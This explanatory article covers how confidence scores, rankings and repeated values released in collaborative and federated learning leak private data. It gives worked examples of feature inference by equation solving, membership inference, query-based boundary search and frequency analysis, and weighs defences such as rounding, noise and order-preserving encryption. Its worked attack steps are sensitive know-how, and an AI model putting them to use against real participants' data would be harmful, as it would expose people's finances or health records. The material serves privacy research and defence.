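# Privacy leakage from confidence scores in collaborative learning

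## What participants share in collaborative learning

In collaborative learning, several organisations or devices train or use a machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. They do this because they often cannot pool their records. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, list privacy legislation and concerns about data ownership among the obstacles, and give healthcare and finance as typical fields. Participants therefore share information computed from their records, sometimes the model's weights and sometimes only its predictions, which usually come with a score for every possible answer. Those scores depend on private data, so anyone who receives them may be able to infer information about that data.

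### From logits to a label

A classifier is a model that sorts an input into one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a bank's classifier sorts credit-card applications into three: approve, refer to a human, decline. For each application the model first computes one raw number per class. These are the logits, and they can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into scores between 0 and 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

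v_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_c))

Here z_k is the logit for class k, v_k is its score, and c is the number of classes. If the logits are 3, 1 and 0, the powers of e are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which total 23.80. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.844 for approve, 0.114 for refer and 0.042 for decline. This list of scores is the confidence vector, or soft label. The predicted label, or hard label, is the class with the highest score, here "approve".

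An observer cannot recover the logits from the softmax scores, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the scores. Logits of 8, 6 and 5, for example, produce the same scores as logits of 3, 1 and 0. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the differences between logits can still be recovered. In this example, the first two scores are 0.844 and 0.114, and the natural logarithm of the first minus that of the second is about 2, which is the difference between the first two logits.

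Some classifiers produce scores without softmax. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no branches. It gives its chosen class a score of 1 and every other class 0, so its confidence vector gives no information beyond the predicted label. A random forest is a collection of such trees, and each class's score is the fraction of trees that voted for it.

### Three arrangements, and who sees the output

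In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. Luo and colleagues use the example of a bank deciding on credit-card applications. The bank has each applicant's age and income, while a fintech company has the same person's deposits and online shopping habits. Only the bank has the labels, the record of which applications deserved approval, so it is the active party. The fintech company is a passive party, which only supplies features.

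During training, each passive party runs its own part of the model on its own features and sends the active party an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises those features. The active party combines the embeddings into a prediction and sends back gradients, which each party uses to adjust its part of the model. Passive parties do not see the task or the labels, according to *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026).

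The parties continue to exchange information after training ends. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that each party holds only part of the model, so they must cooperate on every new prediction. When someone applies for a card, the bank sends the applicant's ID to the company, the company looks up the matching features, and the two run a joint protocol that gives the confidence vector only to the bank. Luo and colleagues also assume that the bank has the trained model's parameters, since it needs them to interpret its decisions.

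Federated distillation suits parties that want to keep their own model designs. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, set out an early and influential version. Each participant trains its own model on a public dataset that everyone can access, and then on its private data. After that the participants work in rounds:

1. Each participant runs its model on the same public examples and sends the class scores to a central server.
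2. The server averages the scores and sends the average back.
3. Each participant trains its model to match the average, then trains a little more on its private data.

Li and Wang report that collaboration among ten participants raised the models' accuracy by an average of 20% over what they could reach alone. The server receives every participant's scores on every public example it uses, while the other participants receive only the average.

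In Li and Wang's design, participants send logits, the scores before softmax is applied. Other designs send confidence vectors (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025, *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*). Some designs soften the scores by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 2, the bank's scores of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The less likely classes get higher scores, which helps the receiving model learn which classes resemble each other.

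Federated distillation is attractive partly because it can require less communication. Its messages grow with the number of public examples times the number of classes, whereas messages in weight sharing grow with the size of the model. Li and Wang used 5,000 examples per round. With ten classes, that makes 50,000 numbers per participant, whereas many neural networks have millions of weights. However, the "public" dataset is often not ready-made. Freire, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, reviewed 51 studies and found that 77% used synthetic, generated or hybrid reference data.

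In joint prediction, the parties train their models separately and cooperate only on single inputs. Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, describe a hospital that is unsure of a diagnosis and asks other hospitals to label the case. The other hospitals run their own models on the encrypted input, and the parties compute one noisy combined label under encryption. Only the asking hospital sees this label, which it can use to improve its own model.

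In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) give a more general definition of the arrangement, in which the input, the models and each model's prediction must stay hidden, while the final output may go to the client or to a restricted set of parties. The definition does not require the final output to be only a label.

In horizontal federated learning, the better-known form, participants hold the same features about different people and share much more. Each participant sends its model's weights or gradients to a server and receives a copy of the whole joint model. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that these updates also leak information, using an attack that inferred with 99% precision whether a specific location profile was in the training data.

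### Output formats, from fullest to sparsest

The system's designer can choose how much of the prediction to release. The table shows the common options for the bank's example, roughly from most to least informative.

| Output | What the observer receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | Nothing |
| Full scores | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | The constant that softmax discards |
| Rounded scores (one decimal) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | Small differences in size |
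| Top-k scores (here k = 1) | Approve, 0.844 | The scores of all lower classes |
| Ranking | Approve, refer, decline | The magnitude of every score |
| Label | Approve | Everything about the other classes |
| Noisy label | Usually approve, sometimes another class | Certainty that this was the model's answer |

Logits determine the full scores, and the full scores determine every less detailed output, down to the label. The outputs between the full scores and the label don't all have a fixed order. Rounding keeps a coarse score for every class, while a top-1 output keeps one score to full precision, so which of them helps an observer more depends on what the observer is after. The order also depends on the number of classes. With three classes, releasing the top two scores is the same as releasing all three, because the scores add up to 1.

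Unlike the other entries in the table, a noisy label involves chance. In the hospital example, the other hospitals' models each vote for a class, random noise changes the vote counts slightly, and the asking hospital learns only which class then has the most votes. The noise rarely changes the winner unless the vote is close, in which case the same input could produce a different label on another run.

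### What an observer may try to infer

Most research in this area assumes a semi-honest, or honest-but-curious, observer, which follows the protocol exactly but tries to infer private information from the messages it receives. An example is a bank that runs the agreed protocol and afterwards studies the scores.

Under this assumption, the observer can do more than the name suggests. In the setting that Shi and colleagues study, the server may not alter the learning process, but it does choose the public examples on which every participant's model makes predictions. Luo and colleagues also let the bank collude with passive parties. In the extreme case, all parties but one collude against the remaining one.

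An observer may try to learn several kinds of information. In feature inference, it tries to work out another party's input values from the joint model's output. In the setting of Luo and colleagues, the bank uses the applicant's age and income, the confidence vector, and the model's parameters to try to estimate the deposits and shopping habits that the fintech company never disclosed. This can work even if the applicant is not in anyone's training data.

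Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, if a medical study includes only patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis. This example and the definitions of membership inference and model extraction used here come from a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025 (NIST, 2025).

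Models tend to give higher confidence to examples they trained on, and attackers exploit this. One simple attack that NIST describes computes the model's loss on a record, which for a typical classifier is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. A score of 0.844, for example, gives a loss of 0.17. If the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. An observer who receives only labels cannot compute the loss, although some attacks use labels alone.

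Property inference is a related but coarser attack that targets facts about a dataset as a whole. For example, Shi and colleagues try to infer what share of a participant's training data belongs to each class.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers. It directly harms the model's owner, who may have spent a lot on it. NIST notes that attackers often use extraction as a step towards more powerful attacks, which become possible once they know the model's weights.

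### Why encryption does not limit what the result reveals

Cryptography can hide almost everything in collaborative learning except the result. Homomorphic encryption lets a party compute on data it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets parties who distrust each other compute a function of their combined inputs while revealing only the output.

A secure protocol does not prevent the output itself from revealing private data. Suppose the bank and the fintech company securely compute the sum of an applicant's income and deposits, and only the bank receives the total, 70,000. The bank already knows that the income is 50,000, so it can work out that the deposits are 20,000, even though the protocol worked correctly. A real model is more complicated than a sum, but its output still depends on the company's data. Luo and colleagues therefore assume a protocol that discloses only the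 prediction, and base their attacks on it.

NIST's blog post *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* distinguishes input privacy, which prevents an adversary from learning about what goes into the system, from output privacy, which prevents an adversary from learning about the training data from the output. The post treats trained models as the output, but the distinction applies equally to released predictions. Choquette-Choo and colleagues make a similar distinction between confidentiality and privacy. A complete system needs both, according to NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, which describes differential privacy as the strongest known form of output privacy.

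### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal by making the result partly random. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one data point, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an observer learns very little about whether the record was there. With ε = 1 it is about 2.7. Large values are still common because small ones reduce accuracy. According to NIST, the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, which makes the factor more than 300 million. A bound that large guarantees very little privacy, though the actual leakage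 may be much smaller.

Nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the output further. Designers can also track how the losses from repeated releases add up, which matters for systems that answer thousands of queries.

The protection a given ε offers also depends on whether the two datasets differ by one record or by all of one participant's records. Melis and colleagues call these record-level and participant-level guarantees. Record-level guarantees bound membership inference but do not prevent inferences about a group of records, such as everything one hospital holds. Participant-level guarantees cover those inferences too, but Melis and colleagues knew of no mechanism that achieved them with an accurate model and only a few participants. Differential privacy does not prevent model extraction, NIST notes, because it protects the training data and not the model. A guarantee about training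 records also does not protect the new credit-card applicant, whose deposits are used only when the bank requests a prediction.

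## How score magnitudes reveal hidden inputs

The leak is easiest to work out for logistic regression, because the observer needs only algebra. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get one logit per class, and applies softmax. If the bank knows the weights, its own features and the confidence vector, the only unknowns are the fintech company's features. Luo and colleagues call the calculation that recovers them the equality solving attack. Yu and colleagues class it as a feature inference attack that uses the prediction output.

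### From scores to equations

Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln v_k = z_k − ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_c))

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the observer subtracts one class's logarithm from another's:

ln(v_k / v_j) = z_k − z_j

The logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between their logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so each difference gives a linear equation in those features. The bank can calculate its own features' contribution and subtract it, which leaves only the company's features unknown.

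With c classes, c − 1 gaps determine all the others. In the bank's case, the approve–refer gap and the refer–decline gap add up to the approve–decline gap, so three scores give two equations. If the equations are independent, meaning that none follows from the others, and there are at most c − 1 hidden features, only one set of values fits and the bank recovers the features exactly. The equations may not be independent, for example if two classes put the same weights on all the company's features.

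A model with two classes exposes one hidden feature in this way, and a model with eleven classes exposes ten. Luo and colleagues confirmed the eleven-class result with zero error on a real dataset. They suggest parties compare the number of classes with the number of features they contribute before collaborating.

### A worked example

Luo and colleagues illustrate the attack with a three-class model that has these weights:

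| Class | Age | Income | Deposits | Online purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| Refer | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Decline | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The applicant is 25, has an income of 2,000 and deposits of 8,000, and makes 3 online purchases in an average period. The logits are 6.67, 4.34 and 3.80, which softmax turns into scores of 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. The original example does not name the classes, so the names here are the ones used earlier for the bank.

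The bank sees the scores, the age and the income. It wants the deposits, a, and the purchases, b. It starts with the logarithms of the score ratios:

- ln(0.867 / 0.084) = 2.334
- ln(0.084 / 0.049) = 0.539

For the approve–refer gap, the bank subtracts the "refer" weights from the "approve" weights, which gives 0.02, −0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.01. Its own features contribute 0.02 × 25 − 0.0003 × 2,000 = −0.1. The equation is therefore −0.1 + 0.0003a + 0.01b = 2.334, or

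0.0003a + 0.01b = 2.434

For the refer–decline gap, the differences are 0.05, 0.0004, −0.0002 and 0.03, and the bank's features contribute 1.25 + 0.8 = 2.05. This gives

−0.0002a + 0.03b = −1.511

Multiplying the approve–refer equation by 3 and subtracting the refer–decline equation removes b and leaves 0.0011a = 8.813, so a ≈ 8,011.8. Substituting this into either equation gives b ≈ 3.05. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the errors come entirely from rounding the scores to three decimals.

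With scores rounded to two decimals (0.87, 0.08 and 0.05), the logarithms become 2.386 and 0.470, and the same steps give deposits of about 8,218 and purchases of about 2.12. The deposits are within 3% of the truth, but the purchases are 29% too low. The error in purchases is larger because purchases have little influence on the scores. An error of 0.1 in the refer–decline logarithm changes the estimated purchases by 2.7 but the estimated deposits by only 91. Rounding also affects the logarithms of small scores more, because a logarithm depends on relative changes. Rounding 0.867 to 0.87 hardly changes its logarithm, while rounding 0.084 to 0.08 changes it by about 0.05.

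Rounded to one decimal, the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the bank cannot use the refer–decline equation and has only a rough version of the other one. In tests, rounding to one decimal defeated this attack, but not every attack.

Now suppose that the bank receives only the label "approve". It learns that the "approve" logit is at least as large as the other two. Compared with "refer", this means

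0.0003a + 0.01b ≥ 0.1

Comparing the label with "decline" gives 1.95 + 0.0001a + 0.04b ≥ 0, which is true for any non-negative deposits and purchases, so it adds no information. The remaining inequality excludes only applicants with both deposits below about 333 and fewer than 10 purchases. If deposits can range from 0 to 20,000 and purchases from 0 to 20, the label rules out about 0.4% of the possible combinations.

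### How much information each output can carry

Counting the possible outputs gives a rough measure of this difference. An output with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (Heusser and Malacaria, 2010) sets out this rule for ordinary computer programs, where N is the number of outputs an observer can tell apart.

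Three scores in steps of 0.001 that add up to 1 can take 1,002 × 1,001 / 2 = 501,501 different combinations. The table gives the count for coarser outputs.

| Released output | Possible values | Most it can carry | What the bank learns in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, three decimals | 501,501 | 18.9 bits | Deposits 8,012, purchases 3.05 |
| Scores, two decimals | 5,151 | 12.3 bits | Deposits 8,218, purchases 2.12 |
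| Scores, one decimal | 66 | 6.0 bits | One rough equation |
| Label | 3 | 1.6 bits | One weak inequality |

The gap widens with more classes. A ten-class label carries at most 3.3 bits, while ten scores to three decimals can carry about 71.

These figures are upper limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower. An output reaches its limit only when all its values are equally likely. If the bank's model approves 90% of applicants and refers and declines 5% each, the label carries about 0.57 bits on average, not 1.6. Some of that information is about the applicant's age and income, which the bank already has.

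Heusser and Malacaria give the extreme case of a program that reports whether a guess at a random 64-bit password is correct. With two possible outputs, it can leak at most 1 bit per guess on average, but the actual average is only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The rare correct guess, however, reveals the whole password. Similarly, an unusual label may reveal much more about one applicant than the average suggests.

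A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, explains why a sparser output cannot reveal more than the fuller output it comes from. Let X be the hidden features, V the confidence vector, and Y anything computed from V alone, such as a rounded vector or a label. Then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; V)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality still holds if the computation adds random noise unrelated to X. Intuitively, it holds because anyone who has the scores can work out the label and then run any attack that uses it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, which can be zero, as it is for a decision tree.

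### When there are more unknowns than equations

A company often contributes more features than the model has classes. Infinitely many feature values then fit the equations, but the observer may still be able to narrow some of them to a small range. Suppose the bank has only the approve–refer equation for the two unknowns, as it would with a two-class model, and knows that deposits lie between 0 and 20,000 and purchases between 0 and 20. Since purchases can contribute at most 0.2 to the total of 2.434, the deposits must lie between about 7,447 and 8,113. Comparing the number of features with the number of classes is therefore not enough to show that the features are private.

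Luo and colleagues use least squares to choose among the possible solutions, which here means taking the one with the smallest sum of squares. With both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this gives estimates of about 8,104 for deposits and about 0.27 for purchases in the example. The deposits estimate is close to the true value, but the method pulls the purchases estimate towards zero because the equation hardly depends on purchases.

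Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, worked out the average error of this estimate exactly. If X is the vector of d hidden features, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and A is the matrix of known coefficients, the mean squared error per feature is

MSE = (1/d) · E‖(I − A⁺A)X‖²

The pseudoinverse A⁺ gives the smallest solution. Multiplying X by A⁺A keeps the part of the features that the equations determine, and the error is the average squared size of the remaining part, (I − A⁺A)X. The error is zero if the equations are independent and there are at least as many equations as hidden features.

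The company can calculate this error without seeing the bank's weights or the scores. Rassouli and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds that the company can usually calculate before training, so it can estimate the risk before agreeing to take part.

They found that least squares is often a poor attack. On three of their four datasets, an observer who ignored the scores and guessed 0.5 for every rescaled feature usually did better. A better attack picks the solution closest to that midpoint. Rassouli and colleagues prove that its average error is never larger than the error from guessing 0.5, and that also requiring every feature to stay within its valid range never makes the estimate worse. Which attack works best still depends on the data. In the bank example, the solution closest to the midpoint gives about 9.9 purchases, which is further from the true 3 than the least-squares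 estimate, because this applicant is near the bottom of the range.

Knowing what kind of feature is hidden can help as much as another equation. Rassouli and colleagues give the example x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, where both features lie between 0 and 1. Many pairs satisfy this equation, but if x₁ records marital status and can only be 0 or 1, the only solution is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5.

### Two proposed changes to the model's output

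Rassouli and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the scores unchanged. A bank that can approve only some applications may need to know that one applicant scored 0.9 and another 0.6, which two "approve" labels would not show. In their defence, the company transforms its features before training and keeps the transformation secret. The simplest version replaces each rescaled feature x with 1 − x. If the training method has a single best solution, the weights adjust to match and the predictions stay the same. When the bank solves its equations, it recovers the transformed features, so deposits of 8,000 on a scale up to 20,000 look like 12,000.

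Rassouli and colleagues note that the protection fails if the observer learns the secret transformation. They also assume that the bank knows nothing about how the company's features are distributed. A bank that knows roughly how much its customers usually save might notice that the values are reversed.

Their other defence changes the released scores. The coordinator, which combines the parties' results and releases the prediction, adds noise to the logits before softmax. For a given amount of noise, it chooses the direction that most worsens the observer's solution. It also raises the winning class's logit enough to keep the label unchanged, so the bank loses only the exact scores. In the simpler of their two versions, the noise depends only on the weights, the winning class and the amount of noise allowed. A bank that knows the weights and learns that amount could therefore subtract the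 noise.

### What many answers add

The most information n outputs can carry is n times the limit for one output. Twelve three-class labels could in principle carry as much as one confidence vector to three decimals. The actual total may be much smaller. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an example in which ten copies of a leaky system together leaked 0.13 on a measure based on the chance of guessing the secret in one try, while the upper bound calculated from the system's capacity was 4.11.

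More queries don't always reveal more information. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a query adds nothing. Predictions about other applicants don't help the linear attack either, because each applicant adds new unknowns along with new equations. Rassouli and colleagues show that solving all the equations together is no more accurate than solving them one applicant at a time.

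The bank can learn more if it changes its own input. Suppose it receives only labels but can submit false incomes for the same applicant. In the example, the label changes from "approve" to "refer" at an income of about 9,767. The bank can locate that point to within 5 in twelve queries by starting with a range of 2,000 to 20,000 and testing the middle of the remaining range each time. The two logits are equal at that income, so 0.02 × 25 − 0.0003 × 9,767 + 0.0003a + 0.01b = 0, and 0.0003a + 0.01b is about 2.43. The bank can therefore get the approve–refer equation from labels alone. It cannot get the refer–decline equation this way, because no realistic age and income make those two classes tie for first place. A bank that submits false incomes is no longer semi-honest, but Yu and colleagues describe a published attack on scores that also assumes the observer can submit any input.

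Repeated queries also weaken defences that draw fresh noise each time. In *PRIVEE*, Madabushi, Ali and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that changes the magnitudes of the scores but keeps their order. Its simplest form multiplies each score by a random factor from a range that depends on the score's rank. They prove that a single release is consistent with infinitely many confidence vectors. But if an observer sees many releases for the same input, the smallest value for each class approaches the bottom of its range, and dividing that value by the lowest possible factor closely estimates the original score. Madabushi and colleagues therefore say that the defence needs a limit on the number of queries.

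An observer who sees many answers can estimate a hidden feature even without knowing the model's weights. Rassouli and colleagues prove this only for a single hidden feature x between 0 and 1, where the observer sees w·x + b for many people but knows neither w nor b. If the sample is large enough, someone's value will be close to 0 and someone else's close to 1. The observer can match the smallest and largest results to these ends and place everyone else in between. It must also know whether w and b have the same sign, or in some cases the sign of each, because otherwise it may be unable to tell x from 1 − x.

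Past scores can also expose people whose scores the bank never received. *Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Varasteh, 2023) describes an attack in which the bank trains its own classifier on its own features and labels, uses it to guess a person's confidence vector, and puts the guess into the same equations. Using a small number of real scores from earlier predictions made the guesses much better. The guess for a new person comes only from the bank's own features, so this attack can exploit only general relationships between the two parties' data. Defences that change only the released scores cannot prevent it completely, so Varasteh proposes distorting the company's weights before the bank sees them.

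### Where the algebra stops

The exact result requires that the observer knows the weights, the scores are precise, and the logits are linear in the hidden features. The parties could hide the weights by keeping the model encrypted. Luo and colleagues say this could reduce the risk, but the bank could then no longer check whether the model is reasonable or explain its decisions.

In a neural network that ends in softmax, the score ratios still give the exact gaps between logits. But the hidden layers make each logit a non-linear function of the features, so the bank can no longer solve for the features with linear equations. Decision trees and random forests have no logits to recover. If 40 of a forest's 100 trees vote for one class, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose those 40 trees, far too many for the bank to check. For these models, Luo and colleagues use different attacks, including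 one that learns from many accumulated predictions how the two parties' features are related.

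## What the order of scores and repeated values reveal

The equality solving attack needs the numerical values of the scores, so a system could hide them by releasing only the order of the classes or by replacing each score with a code. An observer may still see which of two scores is larger and whether two scores are equal.

### How much a ranking can carry

Ten classes can be ranked in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so a full ranking can carry up to 21.8 bits (log₂ 10!). The label alone can carry up to 3.3 bits, and ten scores rounded to three decimals can carry about 71.

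A linear model with few hidden features cannot produce most of these orders. For any two classes, the feature values where their logits tie form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features. The two classes swap order across it. These hyperplanes divide the space of possible feature values into regions, each with its own ranking. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes this geometry for three classes and two features, where there are six regions and each class ranks first in two of them.

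*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives a rule for counting the rankings. If Q(K, d) is the number of rankings that K classes can produce with d hidden features, then

Q(K, d) = Q(K − 1, d) + (K − 1) · Q(K − 1, d − 1)

The bank's own features add a known constant to each logit, so the count starts from one ranking when there is only one class or no hidden feature. With ten classes, there are at most 46 rankings for one hidden feature and 916 for two, or 5.5 and 9.8 bits. Both are far below the 21.8 bits of an unrestricted ranking but above the label's 3.3 bits.

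### How a ranking narrows down hidden features

Consider again the applicant aged 25 with an income of 2,000, whose deposits (a) and online purchases (b) the bank wants to know. The bank knows the weights but now receives only the ranking "approve, refer, decline". Each neighbouring pair gives an inequality:

- Approve ranks above refer: 0.0003a + 0.01b ≥ 0.1
- Refer ranks above decline: 0.0002a − 0.03b ≤ 2.05

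The refer–decline inequality limits deposits to 10,250 + 150b. If deposits can range from 0 to 20,000 and purchases from 0 to 20, the ranking rules out about 42% of the possible combinations, while the label "approve" rules out 0.4%. If all combinations are equally likely, the bank learns about 1 bit on average from the ranking for an applicant of this age and income, and about 0.04 bits from the label.

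The bank could take the Chebyshev centre of the remaining region, the centre of the smallest ball that contains the whole region, as its single estimate. Rassouli and colleagues use this point in their attacks with exact scores because it minimises the worst possible error. With both features rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the centre is at deposits of about 6,600 and 10 purchases if the bank knows the ranking, and at 10,000 and 10 if it knows only the label. The true values are 8,000 and 3, so the ranking slightly improves the estimate of deposits but not that of purchases.

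A bank that submits false incomes can learn much more. With labels alone, it could find only the approve–refer equation. With rankings, it can also find the income at which refer and decline swap second place, which is 650. If the bank repeatedly halves a starting range of 0 to 2,000, it can locate that point to within 2 in ten queries. The tie gives −0.0002a + 0.03b ≈ −1.51. By combining this with the approve–refer equation, 0.0003a + 0.01b ≈ 2.43, the bank can estimate deposits to within about 5 and purchases to within about 0.05.

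In this example, 22 rankings therefore reveal as much as one set of precise scores. The same attack works against any defence that changes the size of the scores but always keeps their order, including the PRIVEE defence of Madabushi and colleagues.

### What equal scores reveal

A deterministic model, meaning one that uses no randomness, always gives equal inputs equal scores. The bank can use this to link applicants:

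1. It groups the applicants who received identical confidence vectors.
2. Within a group, it picks out those with the same age and income, so that only the company's features could differ.
3. If it already knows one applicant's deposits, perhaps from a statement that the applicant submitted, it guesses that the others have similar deposits.

The guess can be wrong, because different inputs can also produce equal scores. Rounding makes this more common. Three scores rounded to one decimal can form 66 combinations that add up to 1, and rounding allows up to 130 more that add up to 0.9 or 1.1. Among any 197 applicants, at least two must therefore have the same rounded scores, whatever their data.

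Scores can also repeat within one confidence vector, for example when a forest gives several classes a score of zero. If a ranking of ten classes shows ties, the number of possible outputs rises from 3,628,800 to 102,247,563, and the most information one output can reveal rises from 21.8 to 26.6 bits.

Repeated scores are especially informative when a decision tree returns class shares, unlike the trees that Luo and colleagues study, which always give the chosen class a score of 1. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, and the scores are the shares of each class among the training records that reached that leaf. If 40 past applicants reached a leaf, and the bank approved 31, referred 6 and declined 3, every new applicant who reaches it gets scores of 0.775, 0.150 and 0.075.

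A recurring score vector usually comes from the same leaf of the decision tree. A bank that knows the tree can look up the branches leading to that leaf, which may show, for example, that deposits exceed 5,000. A bank that doesn't know the tree can still see which applicants probably share a leaf, and researchers have used score vectors as leaf markers to copy trees from a commercial service. These markers are imperfect because two leaves can have the same class shares, most often when all the training records in each belong to one class.

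Exact shares also narrow down how many training records a leaf holds. For example, a score of exactly 0.775 equals 31/40, which cannot be simplified, so the leaf holds 40 training records or a multiple of 40.

Repeated scores are weaker evidence in a random forest whose scores are vote fractions. With 100 trees and three classes, only 5,151 score vectors are possible, so two applicants with equal scores may have taken different paths through most of the trees.

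Repeated scores are different from repeated training records. If a record appears several times in the training data, the model fits it more closely and may become more confident about it. If a leaf holds three approved applicants and two declined ones, "approve" scores 0.60. Entering one of the approved records three times would raise that score to 5/7, or 0.71. To detect the repetition, an observer would have to interpret the size of the score, not just notice that the same score recurs.

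### Matching repeated values to groups

An observer who knows how common each group is in the population can sometimes work out which group a repeated score belongs to. Suppose the company contributes only one feature, a savings band. The bank knows from public statistics that 20% of people like its applicants have low savings, 50% have medium savings and 30% have high savings. It receives these "approve" scores for ten applicants of the same age and income:

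| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The score 0.63 appears five times, 0.86 three times and 0.41 twice. The bank matches the most common score to the most common band, and so on. It concludes that A, C, E, G and J have medium savings; B, F and I have high savings; and D and H have low savings.

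This method is called frequency analysis. The philosopher al-Kindi described it in the ninth century as a way to break ciphers, according to Naveed, Kamara and Wright (*Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, 2015). It doesn't use the sizes of the scores or the weights, so it would work just as well if the company replaced the three scores with the letters X, Y and Z.

The bank can also match the values without population statistics if higher savings always raise the score and all three bands are present. It sorts the three distinct scores and matches them to the bands from lowest to highest.

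The counts in this example match the population shares exactly, but counts in small samples often don't. In a random group of ten, the three counts fall in the same order as the population shares only about 34% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, they almost always do. Frequency analysis is also less reliable when several groups are about equally common.

### Order-preserving encryption

Order-preserving encryption replaces each number with a code, called a ciphertext, so that larger numbers get larger codes. This lets a cloud server search an encrypted database for all patients aged 40 to 50, for example. When applied to confidence scores, it hides the exact values but keeps the class ranking.

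The standard form is deterministic, so the same number always gets the same code under a given key. It therefore preserves repeated values as well as order. If 0.41, 0.63 and 0.86 become 17, 52 and 80, the bank can match codes to savings bands exactly as before.

The codes can also reveal something about magnitude. Maffei, Reinert and Schröder note in *On the Security of Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption* (2017) that one well-known scheme leaks roughly the first half of each encrypted value.

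What the bank can compare also depends on the key. If the system uses a new key for each confidence vector, the bank can compare only the scores within each vector. If it uses one key throughout, the bank can also see which of two applicants scored higher and which applicants scored the same.

Naveed and colleagues measured what such leaks reveal in a simulated hospital database. They used 2009 patient records from 200 large US hospitals as the encrypted data. They estimated how common each value should be from 2004 records, which came almost entirely from other hospitals. For columns whose encryption revealed only which entries were equal, they matched codes to values so that the two sets of frequencies agreed as closely as possible. For columns whose encryption also preserved order, they used each code's rank as well. For example, a code higher than 90% of the others probably stands for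 a value higher than about 90% of the 2004 values.

| Attribute | Recovered from repeats | Recovered from repeats and order |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk (4 values) | All patients at 99% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Disease severity (4 values) | All patients at 51% of hospitals | All patients at every hospital |
| Length of stay (365 values) | At least 83% of patients at 50% of hospitals | At least 99.77% of patients at every hospital |
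| Age (125 values) | At least 10% of patients at 84.5% of hospitals | At least 99% of patients at 82.5% of hospitals |

Order made the biggest difference for age. Many ages are about equally common, so frequencies alone barely distinguish them, but their order does.

These results come from databases rather than confidence scores. Each database column held the sensitive value itself, each hospital had thousands of patients, and the attackers had good statistics for the same attributes. A confidence score usually combines several features, and an observer is less likely to know how often each score should occur. The experiment shows that the method can work on real data, but its recovery rates do not apply to collaborative learning.

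### Hiding the repeats

*Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption* (Kerschbaum, 2015) proposed giving every occurrence of a value its own code. In the paper's example, a database holds two women and two men. The women get codes 1 and 2 and the men get 3 and 4, so a search for all women becomes a search for codes 1 to 2. The scheme orders equal values at random. The table compares the two forms of encryption for the ten applicants.

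| Score | Applicants | Deterministic codes | Frequency-hiding codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | D, H | 17, 17 | 2, 1 |
| 0.63 | A, C, E, G, J | 52, 52, 52, 52, 52 | 5, 3, 7, 4, 6 |
| 0.86 | B, F, I | 80, 80, 80 | 9, 10, 8 |

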